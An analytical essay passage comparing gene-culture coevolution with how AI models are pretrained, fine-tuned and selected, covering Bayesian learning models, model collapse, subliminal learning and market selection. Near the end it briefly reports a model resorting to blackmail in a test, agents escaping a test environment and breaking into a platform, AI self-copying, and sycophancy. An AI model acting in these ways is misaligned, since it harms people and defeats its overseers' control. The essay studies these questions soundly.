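Thompson, Kirby and Smith modelled these processes together in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition* (2016), and Kirby explains the simplest version of the model in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017). There are only two types of language, type 0 and type 1, which might differ in whether the verb comes before or after the object. Each person hears some utterances from one randomly chosen member of the previous generation and works out which type that speaker uses. Her genes set her prior, the probability she gives to type 1 before hearing anything. People who speak like the rest of their generation have more children, and the children inherit their genes with occasional mutations.

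A learner combines her prior with what she hears according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the language, $d$ is the data, $P(h)$ is the prior, and $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data if $h$ is true. She adopts whichever language is more probable given the data. Speakers sometimes make mistakes, so an utterance can point to the wrong type.

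Suppose that 10 percent of utterances are mistakes and that each learner hears only two. If both utterances point to type 1, they are 81 times as probable under type 1 as under type 0. If one points each way, they are equally probable under both, and the prior decides. Now give everyone a tiny leaning towards type 1, with a prior of 0.51. A learner whose teacher speaks type 1 will get it wrong only if both utterances are mistakes, which has a probability of 0.01. A learner whose teacher speaks type 0 will switch to type 1 if at least one utterance is a mistake, which has a probability of 0.19. If a share $x$ of one generation speaks type 1, the share in the next is

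$$x' = 0.99x + 0.19(1-x) = 0.19 + 0.80x$$

Starting from an even split, the share rises to 59 percent after one generation and about 90 percent after ten, and it settles at 95 percent. A leaning of 51 to 49 in each person has produced a language that nearly everyone speaks. Without that leaning, the split would have stayed even.

The process depends on how little each person hears. If learners heard four utterances, the share would still approach 93 percent, but it would be only 69 percent after ten generations. Kirby calls the limited sample each learner hears a bottleneck and explains that a tighter bottleneck amplifies a learner's leanings more.

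Over a wide range, the strength of the leaning makes no difference. A prior of 0.98 favours type 1 by 49 to 1, but two utterances of type 0 favour type 0 by 81 to 1, so even this learner follows what she hears. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, describes a version in which each person has 100 genes and her prior is the share of them that favour type 1. With the numbers above, a child born where everyone already speaks type 1 has these chances of learning it:

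| Genes favouring type 1, out of 100 | Probability of learning type 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 49 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.90 |
| 51 to 98 | 0.99 |
| 99 or 100 | 1.00 |

Going from 50 genes to 51 helps a lot, but going from 51 to 98 does nothing. Smith calls these effects unmasking and masking. Culture unmasks a slight leaning by amplifying its consequences until natural selection can act on them. It also masks its strength, because people with weak and strong priors end up speaking the same way. Mutations keep pushing the mix of genes back towards 50 of each kind. A hard constraint improves the chance of learning type 1 by only one percentage point, which is too little to preserve the constraint unless mutations are very rare.

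Kirby reports one simulation in which everyone was born able to learn only one of two languages, type 1, and another in which nobody had an inborn preference. Both populations first heard a nearly even mix of the two languages, with slightly more of type 1. In both, almost everyone ended up speaking type 1, with only a very weak inborn preference for it. Strong inborn constraints evolved only when the researchers removed culture, so that genes alone determined what people spoke.

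### From languages to values

If the same holds for values, a moral rule could be nearly universal without a strong innate basis. Thompson and colleagues extend their conclusion beyond language, arguing that weak biases should be the default assumption wherever culture is involved. But their models are about language, so applying them to values is an inference. That inference would fit well with Heyes's view that people inherit a general sensitivity to social rewards and learn the norms themselves.

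The inference works best for norms that people benefit from sharing, such as speaking the local language or knowing which marriage payments the neighbours expect. Honesty is different, because the only liar in an honest village may benefit greatly from lying. If the village punishes liars, people again benefit from matching the majority, so the model probably applies better to norms that people enforce than to those they leave to conscience.

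The result also depends on learners always adopting the more probable language. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if learners instead choose each language in proportion to its probability, a chain of them ends up reproducing the prior. A prior of 0.51 would then lead to 51 percent of people speaking type 1. Culture would not amplify the leaning, so the strength of the leaning would matter.

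Strong innate biases can still exist if they evolved for some other purpose. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, allow for strong biases that apply to all thinking or that arose for reasons unrelated to language. Among values, an aversion to pain is a likely example. It would have been useful whatever the people around you believed, so culture would not have stopped selection from acting on its strength.

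### When culture moves too fast for genes

Another difficulty is that culture may change too fast for genes to adapt to it. Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen argued that languages are a moving target for genetic evolution. In their model, as Smith describes it, a learner guesses at a feature of the language until she gets it right. Someone with no inborn preference needs two guesses on average. Someone with an inborn preference for one version of the feature needs an average of 1.25 guesses if the language has that version and 5 if it has the other. The preference therefore speeds up learning on average only if the language has the preferred version more than 80 percent of the time. When the language changes often, selection favours people with no preference.

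de Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, think this is too pessimistic, because the model penalises specialists for a mismatch more than it rewards them for a match. They made the gains and losses equal and calculated how often the descendants of a single specialist would take over a population. Among 500 people with a culture that changed about once in ten generations, this was about a third as likely as it would have been without cultural change. Among 15,000 people with a culture that changed every two generations, it was about a tenth as likely. Specialists did better when their presence pulled the culture towards the version they preferred. Fast cultural change therefore makes genetic adaptation less likely without ruling it out.

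Ten generations are about 280 years, and many values change faster than that. In China, the number of children people wanted fell within about one generation. Genes would have little chance to adapt to a preference that changes this quickly, but they could adapt to something more permanent, such as every community having rules and punishing people who break them.

Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, go further and argue that culture is replacing genes as the main way humans adapt. They use a standard equation for the speed of evolution:

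$$\Delta Z = \frac{h^2 S}{G}$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is the change in a trait per unit of time, $h^2$ is the share of the variation that people inherit, $S$ is the strength of selection, and $G$ is the time between generations. For genes, $G$ is the time people take to grow up and have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be seconds. In the earlier example of political attitudes and family size, selection shifted attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations in a 28-year generation. If people passed an attitude on one year after acquiring it, the same $h^2$ and $S$ would produce that shift in a year.

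Waring and Wood expect culture to have the advantage in the other two terms too, at least sometimes. Learners can copy only the best performers, which strengthens selection, and teachers can correct mistakes, which makes inheritance more faithful. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring describes human evolution as "changing gears". He and Wood present this as a theory with a research agenda, and it is much better established that culture evolves faster than genes than that a transition is under way.

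They also suggest tracking the transition by dividing the variance that culture explains in a trait by the variance that culture and genes explain together. This index has the same weakness as heritability. It would be 0.5 in the invented country where genes and community culture each contributed a variance of 4 to attitudes to authority. After a national curriculum cut the cultural variance to 1, the index would drop to 0.2, even though culture affected people as strongly as before.

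If culture changes faster than genes, it should influence them less, because people solve new problems by changing their customs long before selection can act. Smith's example is technology that let humans settle from the tropics to the Arctic with only modest biological changes. AI developers don't face this lag, since they can change the slow process every time they train a new model.

### Tuned models and the next corpus

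Within one model's training, pretraining affects fine-tuning but not the reverse. Fine-tuning changes the weights that pretraining produced, but it doesn't change the corpus. It can affect pretraining only when developers pretrain a successor.

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes such a case. Alibaba's Qwen Team used fine-tuned versions of its previous model, Qwen2, to score candidate texts for the new pretraining corpus and filter out the poor ones. It also used them to sort texts by subject, then reduced the share of e-commerce, social media and entertainment and raised that of science, technology and academic research. Two older models, one specialised in mathematics, wrote additional text, which reward models then filtered. The corpus grew from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. For the programming version, the team used its predecessor, CodeQwen1.5, to write synthetic data on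 a large scale, according to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024).

None of this was meant to pass on values, but deciding which text is informative can change what a model learns about how people praise and blame one another. Much everyday moral argument takes place on social media, and academic papers discuss right and wrong differently.

There is one hint that the new base model, Qwen2.5-7B, inherited a habit from fine-tuned ones. When Gupta and colleagues tested five base models with misleading cues, it abandoned a correct answer 5,580 times, while none of the other four did so more than 280 times. Their comparison could not show whether this happened because tuned models had helped to make its corpus. A proper test would pretrain copies of one network on corpora that differ only in whether tuned models helped to make them.

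Developers can also turn the whole corpus into something like fine-tuning data. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method that rewrites pretraining documents as instructions with answers, then trains a model on them from scratch. A small judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the method keeps only those that score 4 or 5. The highest score goes to answers that address the request without vague, repetitive or unnecessary material. The resulting base model would learn the manner of an assistant before any fine-tuning, although the scoring standard doesn't concern morality.

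In biology, what people learn is not inherited directly, so the children of a woman who learns French are not born knowing any. It can become innate only indirectly, if selection favours people who are born with a readiness for it, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. AI developers can pass on what a tuned model has learned directly, by putting its answers into the next model's pretraining corpus. If pretraining is a kind of cultural learning, however, the Qwen case is less strange, and looks more like one generation choosing and writing the next one's schoolbooks.

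Models also influence later corpora without anyone planning it. People post text that models have written, and developers collect it when they gather web pages for training. People also write about AI, and their writing passes on a model's reputation more than its behaviour. If journalists describe a model as a schemer, later models will be trained on that description, whether or not it was fair.

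### Copying from model to model

When models learn from other models' output, small leanings can grow even if nobody selects anything. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tested this without any training. One model received a text and produced a new version, the next model received that version, and so on. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. Biases too small to notice in a single output could add up, and the texts tended to drift towards particular end points, or attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it varied with the model, the instructions and the starting text. The 95 percent in the example of the two languages is also an attractor, since the population reaches it from any starting mix.

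Something similar can happen when developers train models on other models' text. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Yi Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian inference.

The temperature setting gives a simple example of how such amplification could work. Take the earlier corpus in which 60 percent of greetings are handshakes and 40 percent are bows, and suppose that each new model learns exactly the proportions in the previous model's output. At a temperature of 1, the proportions stay the same apart from chance. At a temperature of $T$, each generation raises the odds of a handshake to the power $1/T$. After $n$ generations they are

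$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{(1/T)^n}$$

At a temperature of 0.8, handshakes rise to only 62 percent in the first generation but to about 98 percent by the tenth. A setting that makes one model slightly conformist can therefore eliminate a minority custom from its descendants. Real corpora mix old human text with new machine text, which would slow the loss.

Some traits can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and another model fine-tuned on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Evidently the numbers carried small traces of the first model's weights, which affected only a network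 that started from nearly the same weights.

This makes it harder to screen unwanted traits out of training data by reading it. The danger to later generations is limited, though, because a new base model that starts from fresh random weights would probably not pick up a predecessor's values this way. It could still learn them from what the predecessor openly wrote.

### Adding selection

All these chains involve copying with errors and biases, but selection also requires that some variants leave more copies than others because of their effects. Experiments with people show how much difference selection can make. In studies that Smith reviews, participants learned invented words for coloured shapes and then passed on what they remembered to the next participant. The languages became simpler until, in many cases, one word covered many things. When the researchers filtered out ambiguous words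 between generations, or had pairs of people use the languages to communicate, the languages developed parts that speakers could recombine, such as one syllable for the colour and another for the shape.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on 50,000 passages, used the fine-tuned model to generate a new set, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on that set, and continued for ten generations. Depending on the condition, they kept every passage, a random 70 percent, or the best 70 percent as scored by a larger model. The larger model checked whether a reader could recover a passage's information, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

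The main measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With no filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To check whether the early rise only reflected the removal of noise, the researchers also started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, but much less than before, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33. Filtering for quality prevented the decline, but random filtering didn't.

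Selection by a useful standard can therefore preserve what copying alone would destroy. But the experiment measures grammar, and a filter for clear passages would keep a clear defence of cruelty as readily as one of kindness. The experiment also did not show coevolution, because every generation began from the same base model. In terms of Thompson and colleagues' model, culture evolved while the genes stayed fixed.

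Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied selection on something closer to a value. In their 2024 experiment, AI agents played a game in which one player can give up resources so that another receives twice as much. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than groups based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those based on GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups gained further when agents could spend resources to punish others. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. The strategies evolved as text in the agents' prompts while the weights stayed the same, so the experiment shows cultural selection working differently on different fixed priors.

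The closest thing in AI to selection on the slow process is developers' choice of how to pretrain. They compare corpora and keep the ones that produce better models. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, for example, compares the performance of models trained on text from successive stages of filtering. In this case the results of pretraining do affect which version of it developers keep, as a gene's effects influence whether it survives.

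Masking could happen in AI training too. Suppose two base models differ in how readily they deceive people, but fine-tuning brings both to the same score on every test the developer runs. The developer then has no reason to prefer the more honest one, just as selection favors neither 51 genes nor 98. The difference could still matter in situations fine-tuning didn't cover, where models seem to fall back on what they learned in pretraining. This is an inference from a model of language evolution, but developers could check it by testing base models before they tune them.

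### The loop through people

Models can also affect later training corpora by changing what people say and write. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in academic talks and podcasts more often used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, although this is less likely in spontaneous podcast conversations. The study is good evidence that people pick up vocabulary from models, but much weaker evidence that they pick up values.

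Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, consider what widespread use of AI might do to human culture over many generations. They adapt a model by Henrich in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short by roughly an amount $\alpha$, but results vary by an amount $\beta$, and a few people surpass the person they copied. If $N$ people learn from the best one, the best skill in the next generation differs from the old by an average of

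$$\beta(\ln N + 0.577) - \alpha$$

Progress therefore depends on variety as well as accuracy. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both errors and variety. In their main comparison, people who use AI for suggestions make errors that are 20 percent smaller, and their results vary 5 percent less. For people who let AI do most of the work, both fall by half.

With 100 people, $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, which are invented values, the formula gives:

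| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Change in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| For suggestions | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| For most of the work | −1.7 | +0.6 |

The average learner does best by handing most of the work to AI, but progress is slowest when learners do this. In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, groups that relied on AI for most of the work were ahead at first, but groups that used it for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations. Handing over the work still spread when people copied whichever way of using AI brought individuals more success. Using AI for suggestions could prevail only when groups competed and people interacted mainly with members of their own group.

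Models of costly norms show the same conflict between individual and group advantage, except that here the choice that rewards the individual reduces variety. The simulation concerns skills, and it assumes the effects of AI on learning instead of measuring them. If moral opinions narrowed in a similar way, people would write less varied text about right and wrong, and the next base model would learn from that text.

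## Where does the comparison break down?

Fine-tuned models can help produce the next model's training data, so AI development has some of the two-way influence that gene-culture coevolution requires. The theory also relies on several other conditions, and AI training meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | In humans | In AI training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate stores of information | Genes and brains | One set of weights that every stage changes | Holds only across model generations |
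| Two routes of inheritance running at once | Parents pass on genes while many people pass on culture | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Holds only across model generations |
| Learners who choose whom to copy | People favour the successful, the prestigious and the majority | Developers choose the data | Fails |
| Two systems whose interests can conflict | A custom can spread while reducing the number of children | Prediction loss and reward can pull apart, but neither leaves descendants | Fails within a model; unproven across generations |
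| A population in which some variants reproduce more | Billions of people | A small number of models, which developers and customers choose | Holds only across model generations, in a weak form |

### One store or two?

Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence*, reviewed computer simulations of evolution and asked which really contain two kinds of inheritance. In their own simulation, each agent has a genome that stays fixed for life and a separate store of behaviour that the genome fills at birth and learning then alters. They contrast this with simulations that have a single store, which learning rewrites and reproduction copies. These single-store simulations are Lamarckian, meaning parents pass on what they have learned along with what they were born with.

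Gene-culture coevolution involves two stores of inherited information, genes and culture, whereas a language model seems to have only one, its weights. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, and afterwards no part of the network belongs to only one stage. Culture can override a person's disposition for life without changing the genes her children inherit, but when fine-tuning overwrites something in a model, that model no longer has it.

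The best repair is to compare the saved base model to a genome, which it could stand in for across a whole family of tuned models. Developers normally save the base model before tuning it, and the saved copy stays the same however many assistants they make from it. Marriott and Chebib describe earlier simulations that worked like this, in which a genome specified a network's starting weights and learning changed only the working network. They count these simulations as having two stores. But the saved base model has no offspring of its own. If the developer pretrains its next base model from random weights, the old file contributes nothing directly, and the separation between the two stores ends with that family.

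The fact that pretraining comes before fine-tuning weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because a person also receives all her genes before any of her culture. Genetic and cultural transmission happen at the same time only in a population, where a child's mother and teacher can be different people, and someone with no children can still teach many pupils.

AI has a second route of inheritance only when one model influences another. A new model gets its architecture and training code from its developers, and may also learn from text that older models wrote or selected. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems capable of evolving could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. They could then evolve quickly, but they would be less like humans, whose genes do not record what they learn.

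### Learners without a choice

In *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, Irons lists habits of imitation, such as copying people of high status. These habits matter to dual-inheritance theory because natural selection can act on them. If people who copied foolish people had fewer surviving children, a tendency to copy more sensibly would have spread.

In pretraining, by contrast, developers choose what the model learns from. Two practices give models some choice, which could partly repair the comparison. Developers sometimes have an older model score texts for a new model's corpus, but the older model applies the developers' standard and faces no consequences for a bad choice. An AI agent that searches the web also chooses which pages to rely on, but it loses what it learned after the task unless someone saves it.

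Selection among AI agents doesn't let them choose whom to copy either. In the donation game described earlier, from Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the experimenters decided that new agents would see the strategies of the survivors, who were the richer half of the previous generation. This condition therefore fails, and the closest equivalent to a child's scepticism about a bad teacher is a filter that someone at the company wrote.

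### When culture works against genes

Two inheritance systems can also favor different traits. Genetic selection favors whatever leaves more copies of a gene, which usually means more surviving children, while cultural selection favors whatever leads more people to adopt a custom. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes cultural fitness as the ability to influence what is in people's minds in the next generation, which need not have anything to do with having children. The two often favor the same thing, as when a recipe that makes a poisonous plant safe helps the cook's children survive, and they go on using the recipe.

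According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, in their 1976 and 1978 papers Boyd and Richerson called it premature to assume a conflict and proposed simple mathematical models instead. In their later essay *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, they argue that some harmful culture is unavoidable. A population can accumulate knowledge that no member could work out alone, but only if learners accept most of what they see around them as sensible. This credulity also lets in harmful beliefs. Natural selection can reduce the harm but can't remove it without also losing the benefit.

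Many evolutionary psychologists disagree. They think harmful behaviour today comes mainly from minds misfiring in surroundings they did not evolve for, not from culture. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a single case because a modern society has both new surroundings and new ideas.

Falling birth rates are a possible example. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Richerson and Boyd in which people can become biological parents, "cultural parents" who influence other people's children, or both. Competing for influential positions takes time and effort away from having a family. Small differences in how likely people are to become cultural parents can then favour behaviour that leads them to have fewer children.

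A simplified calculation with one parent per child shows how. Suppose an ambitious value reduces its holders' number of children by a fraction $c$ but makes them $k$ times as likely to become teachers. Each child takes the value of a teacher with probability $w$, and otherwise that of the parent. While the value is rare, the number of people who hold it grows each generation by the factor

$$(1-w)(1-c) + wk$$

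With $c = 0.2$, $w = 0.2$ and $k = 2$, this is 1.04, so the value spreads even though its holders have a fifth fewer children. If teachers had no influence, the value would shrink by 20 percent a generation. A vow of celibacy, with $c = 1$, spreads only if those who take it are more than five times as likely as others to become teachers.

Marriott and Chebib's simulation produced celibacy that nobody had planned. Its agents move around a network of food sites and die if they run out of energy. Each agent's genome is a long route through the network, with instructions about where to forage, breed, learn alone or exchange knowledge with others. At birth, the agent copies short sections of this route into a second store as plans for a single day. Each morning it picks the plan with the best expected return of food for the energy spent. It can improve its plans by trial and error, and two agents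 that socialise at the same place and time swap the plans they used that day.

Breeding takes time that an agent could spend foraging, so plans without breeding looked better, and agents adopted them and passed them on. Most genomes still allotted a lot of time to breeding, so young agents bred, then learned the local plans and often stopped. In 21 of 100 runs, the population died out within 5,000 days. This collapse could not happen in an earlier version, where agents always had a chance to reproduce.

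The result partly follows from the rule for choosing plans, which counts food and energy but not offspring. Human customs may well discourage parenthood less. But the simulation shows that a conflict requires plans that can outlive the agents using them. What an agent learns by itself dies with it, so this kind of learning, which Marriott and Chebib call tethered, can't depart far from the genome for long. Social learning loosens the tether by letting plans outlast their users, but the plans still need living agents. Marriott and Chebib therefore speak of "a very long leash", much as Wilson did when he gave celibacy as an example of a biological limit.

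Celibacy doesn't always oppose genetic interests. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 530 households of Amdo Tibetans in western China, where families used to send some sons to a monastery. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and men with a monk son had 15 percent more grandchildren than other fathers. This is probably because a monk doesn't compete with his brothers for a wife or the family's property.

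It matters who decides whether a son becomes a monk, because his celibacy can benefit his father genetically but not him. A father is equally related to all his grandchildren, so he gains if his other sons have more than one extra child for each child the monk gives up. The monk shares half of his genes with a child of his own but only a quarter with a brother's child, so he gains only if his brothers have more than two extra children for each one he gives up. Micheletti and colleagues' mathematical model also favoured celibacy only when parents decided. The conflict in these families would then be between father and son rather than between genes and culture.

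The survey can't rule out that families with a monk differed from others in some unmeasured way. It also drew a critical comment, and Micheletti, Ge and colleagues replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023). The Shakers, a celibate sect dating from the 1770s, are a clearer case of conflict. Because every member gives up having children, no one's celibacy benefits a brother inside the community, and the sect depends on converts. Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers as a sect that failed to recruit enough converts.

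### Can prediction loss and reward conflict?

Pretraining and fine-tuning can certainly favour different behaviour. Suppose that when people in the corpus ask a friend about an ugly scarf, 60 percent of the answers are kind lies and 40 percent are the truth. Prediction loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the model tells the truth 40 percent of the time. A reward for honesty is highest when it always does. If fine-tuning raises the share to 90 percent, the loss on the original text becomes

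$$-0.4\ln 0.9 - 0.6\ln 0.1 \approx 1.42$$

The model has become more honest and a worse predictor of what people say about scarves.

Loss and reward conflict in this sense, but neither spreads by being copied, as a gene or a custom does. In the simulation, celibate plans spread because the agents that used them passed them on. A model that predicts well doesn't make more copies of the leanings it learned in pretraining by doing so. Training on prediction loss also usually stops when pretraining ends, whereas genes and culture go on affecting each other's success for as long as there are people.

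The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, uses the same test to argue that language models don't really deceive. He says a gene for false markings on a moth's wings has an interest in fooling birds because its future numbers depend on the outcome, whereas a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. The claim about models seems too strong. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to keep it in service and to make the next one similar, so the flattery affects which models are kept and built, though only through people's decisions.

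A conflict closer to the human one could arise across model generations. Users might like flattering answers and post them online while developers penalise flattery in fine-tuning. If those posts end up in the next model's training data, flattery could reach that model without the developers' approval, much as a celibate order can reach the next generation without its members having children. Each step is plausible, but no one has demonstrated a case of a habit surviving this way despite developers' efforts to remove it.

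### Who sets the objective?

Natural selection has no designer. Nobody decided that hungry people should enjoy food, but those who didn't presumably left fewer descendants. AI companies, by contrast, can write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has done this in its constitution for Claude, and has trained models on documents about the constitution.

Even when no one writes such a document, somebody normally specifies what counts as success. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes an unusual Harvard research project that deliberately departs from this practice by letting artificial agents evolve through natural selection.

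Developers write down the conduct they want from a model, and nothing similar happens in genetic evolution. The contrast with culture is much weaker, because parents, priests and legislators also write down the conduct they want. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that human culture has gradually become less Darwinian, as people codify and redesign laws, languages and religions that once changed without much oversight. If fine-tuning is like culture, training a model on a constitution is like deliberate instruction, such as teaching a catechism, rather than the unplanned drift of customs.

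Pretraining is only partly designed. Engineers chose the objective, which is to predict the next token, but most of the moral content is unplanned because no one decided what millions of writers would say about loyalty or revenge. Unlike a constitution, human genes had no author to choose either the standard of success or the resulting drives.

A written objective can also fail to produce what it describes. After Anthropic's training on the constitution and on stories about admirable AI, the model still resorted to blackmail 19 percent of the time in the fictional test. But a designer can compare the result with the plan and try again, which natural selection can't do.

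### Does the market bring natural selection back?

Companies also compete, and none of them controls what the whole market rewards. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this competition amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. His argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI models differ, some are more successful, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

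Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet these conditions but think that meeting them predicts very little, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, since aggressive dogs were unlikely to leave puppies. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself in competition with other models. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard current AI as domesticated, and they expect selfishness to evolve only if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human control.

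AI development also differs from natural selection in that companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large changes that they have reason to expect will help, whereas mutations are blind and mostly small. For these reasons, Boudry and Friederich treat the market as a weak case of Darwinian evolution. They also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the costs of security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

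The airline comparison works only where customers dislike the harm and can see it. Many users enjoy flattery, so they may not reject a model that flatters them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive rather than domineering. It identifies sycophancy as the danger, since a model that confirms a person's unrealistic beliefs may make those beliefs more extreme. The market could therefore select against selfish models and still produce harmful ones.

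*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when no agent has any strategy. In its experiments, populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on sums with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using reworded copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. The agents received no feedback and were not told there was a market.

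In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, accuracy didn't matter but each token of output cost 1 unit. A third condition removed and replaced agents at random. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
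| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that told agents not to show their working lasted longer, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. Nobody had set out to reward wrong answers, but they became common because agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately. The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone tended to make prompts more thorough, which makes the collapse under the token charge more striking.

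In Boudry's terms, these agents were still domesticated, since people set the prices and ran the replacements. The experiment shows that this label is less reassuring than it sounds, because selection by people can produce a trait that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated doesn't mean safe. The task was also artificial, as most real customers would eventually notice that nine out of ten sums were wrong, though they would find it harder to notice subtly bad advice.

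In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison to domestication is falsely reassuring. They argue that AI could move from "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, to "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Even if the company selected for docility, later users may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, even with many breeders involved. He points out that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims produced many different crops and dogs, and argues that if bad actors breed harmful AI, those people are responsible for the harm.

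Boudry is right that decentralised selection isn't blind, but his answer is more about who is to blame than about what results. If thousands of companies each keep whatever holds users' attention, the result may be much the same as if nobody were choosing.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a dangerous fault appears once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time, yet it would appear about ten times in a million uses. Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a company can run the same faulty model for millions of people at once, which no breeder could do with a faulty dog.

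They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Copying alone is not evolution. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they reproduce without varying, and the same is true of exact copies of a model's weights. In a comment on *What Does AI Want?*, a reader raises a more recent case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face. The reader argues that a system can do harm without malice, just by being very good at pursuing its assigned task. But the break-in isn't natural selection, because the agents did not leave altered descendants that competed with one another.

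If AI systems did begin to reproduce in competition, good behaviour would need some advantage in order to last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this situation and finds that helping people is costly to an AI lineage in the short run. Selection favours it only if the benefits return to the lineages that help, and not at all if this targeting is too inaccurate. A much simpler calculation than the paper's gives the idea. Suppose helpful behaviour costs a lineage a fraction $c$ of its growth, and people give a bonus $b$ to lineages they judge helpful, judging correctly with probability $q$. A helpful lineage gets the bonus with probability $q$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-q$, so helping pays when

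$$(2q-1)\,b > c$$

If being helpful lowers a lineage's growth by 0.1 and being rewarded raises it by 0.2, people have to judge helpfulness correctly more than 75 percent of the time. Below that, the unhelpful lineages grow faster even though everyone is trying to reward the helpful ones.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that, for now, people decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. The small number of major models also weakens the comparison because chance and a few executives' decisions can outweigh any steady advantage. One way to repair the comparison is to drop the requirement that variants reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that a population can evolve in a Darwinian way without reproduction if its mix of variants changes because some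 cope better with their environment. On this view, selection acts whenever customers leave one model for another.

This repair restores selection but not dual inheritance. Human genes and customs can spread separately because a person can have many pupils and no children. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, only the prompts evolved, while the model weights stayed fixed. In the commercial market, customers choose a finished product, so pretraining and fine-tuning succeed or fail together, and one company collects the revenue from both. Models with published weights come closer to the human case, since one company pretrains the base model and others tune it for their own purposes. Even then, a popular tuned version usually brings more users to its base model.

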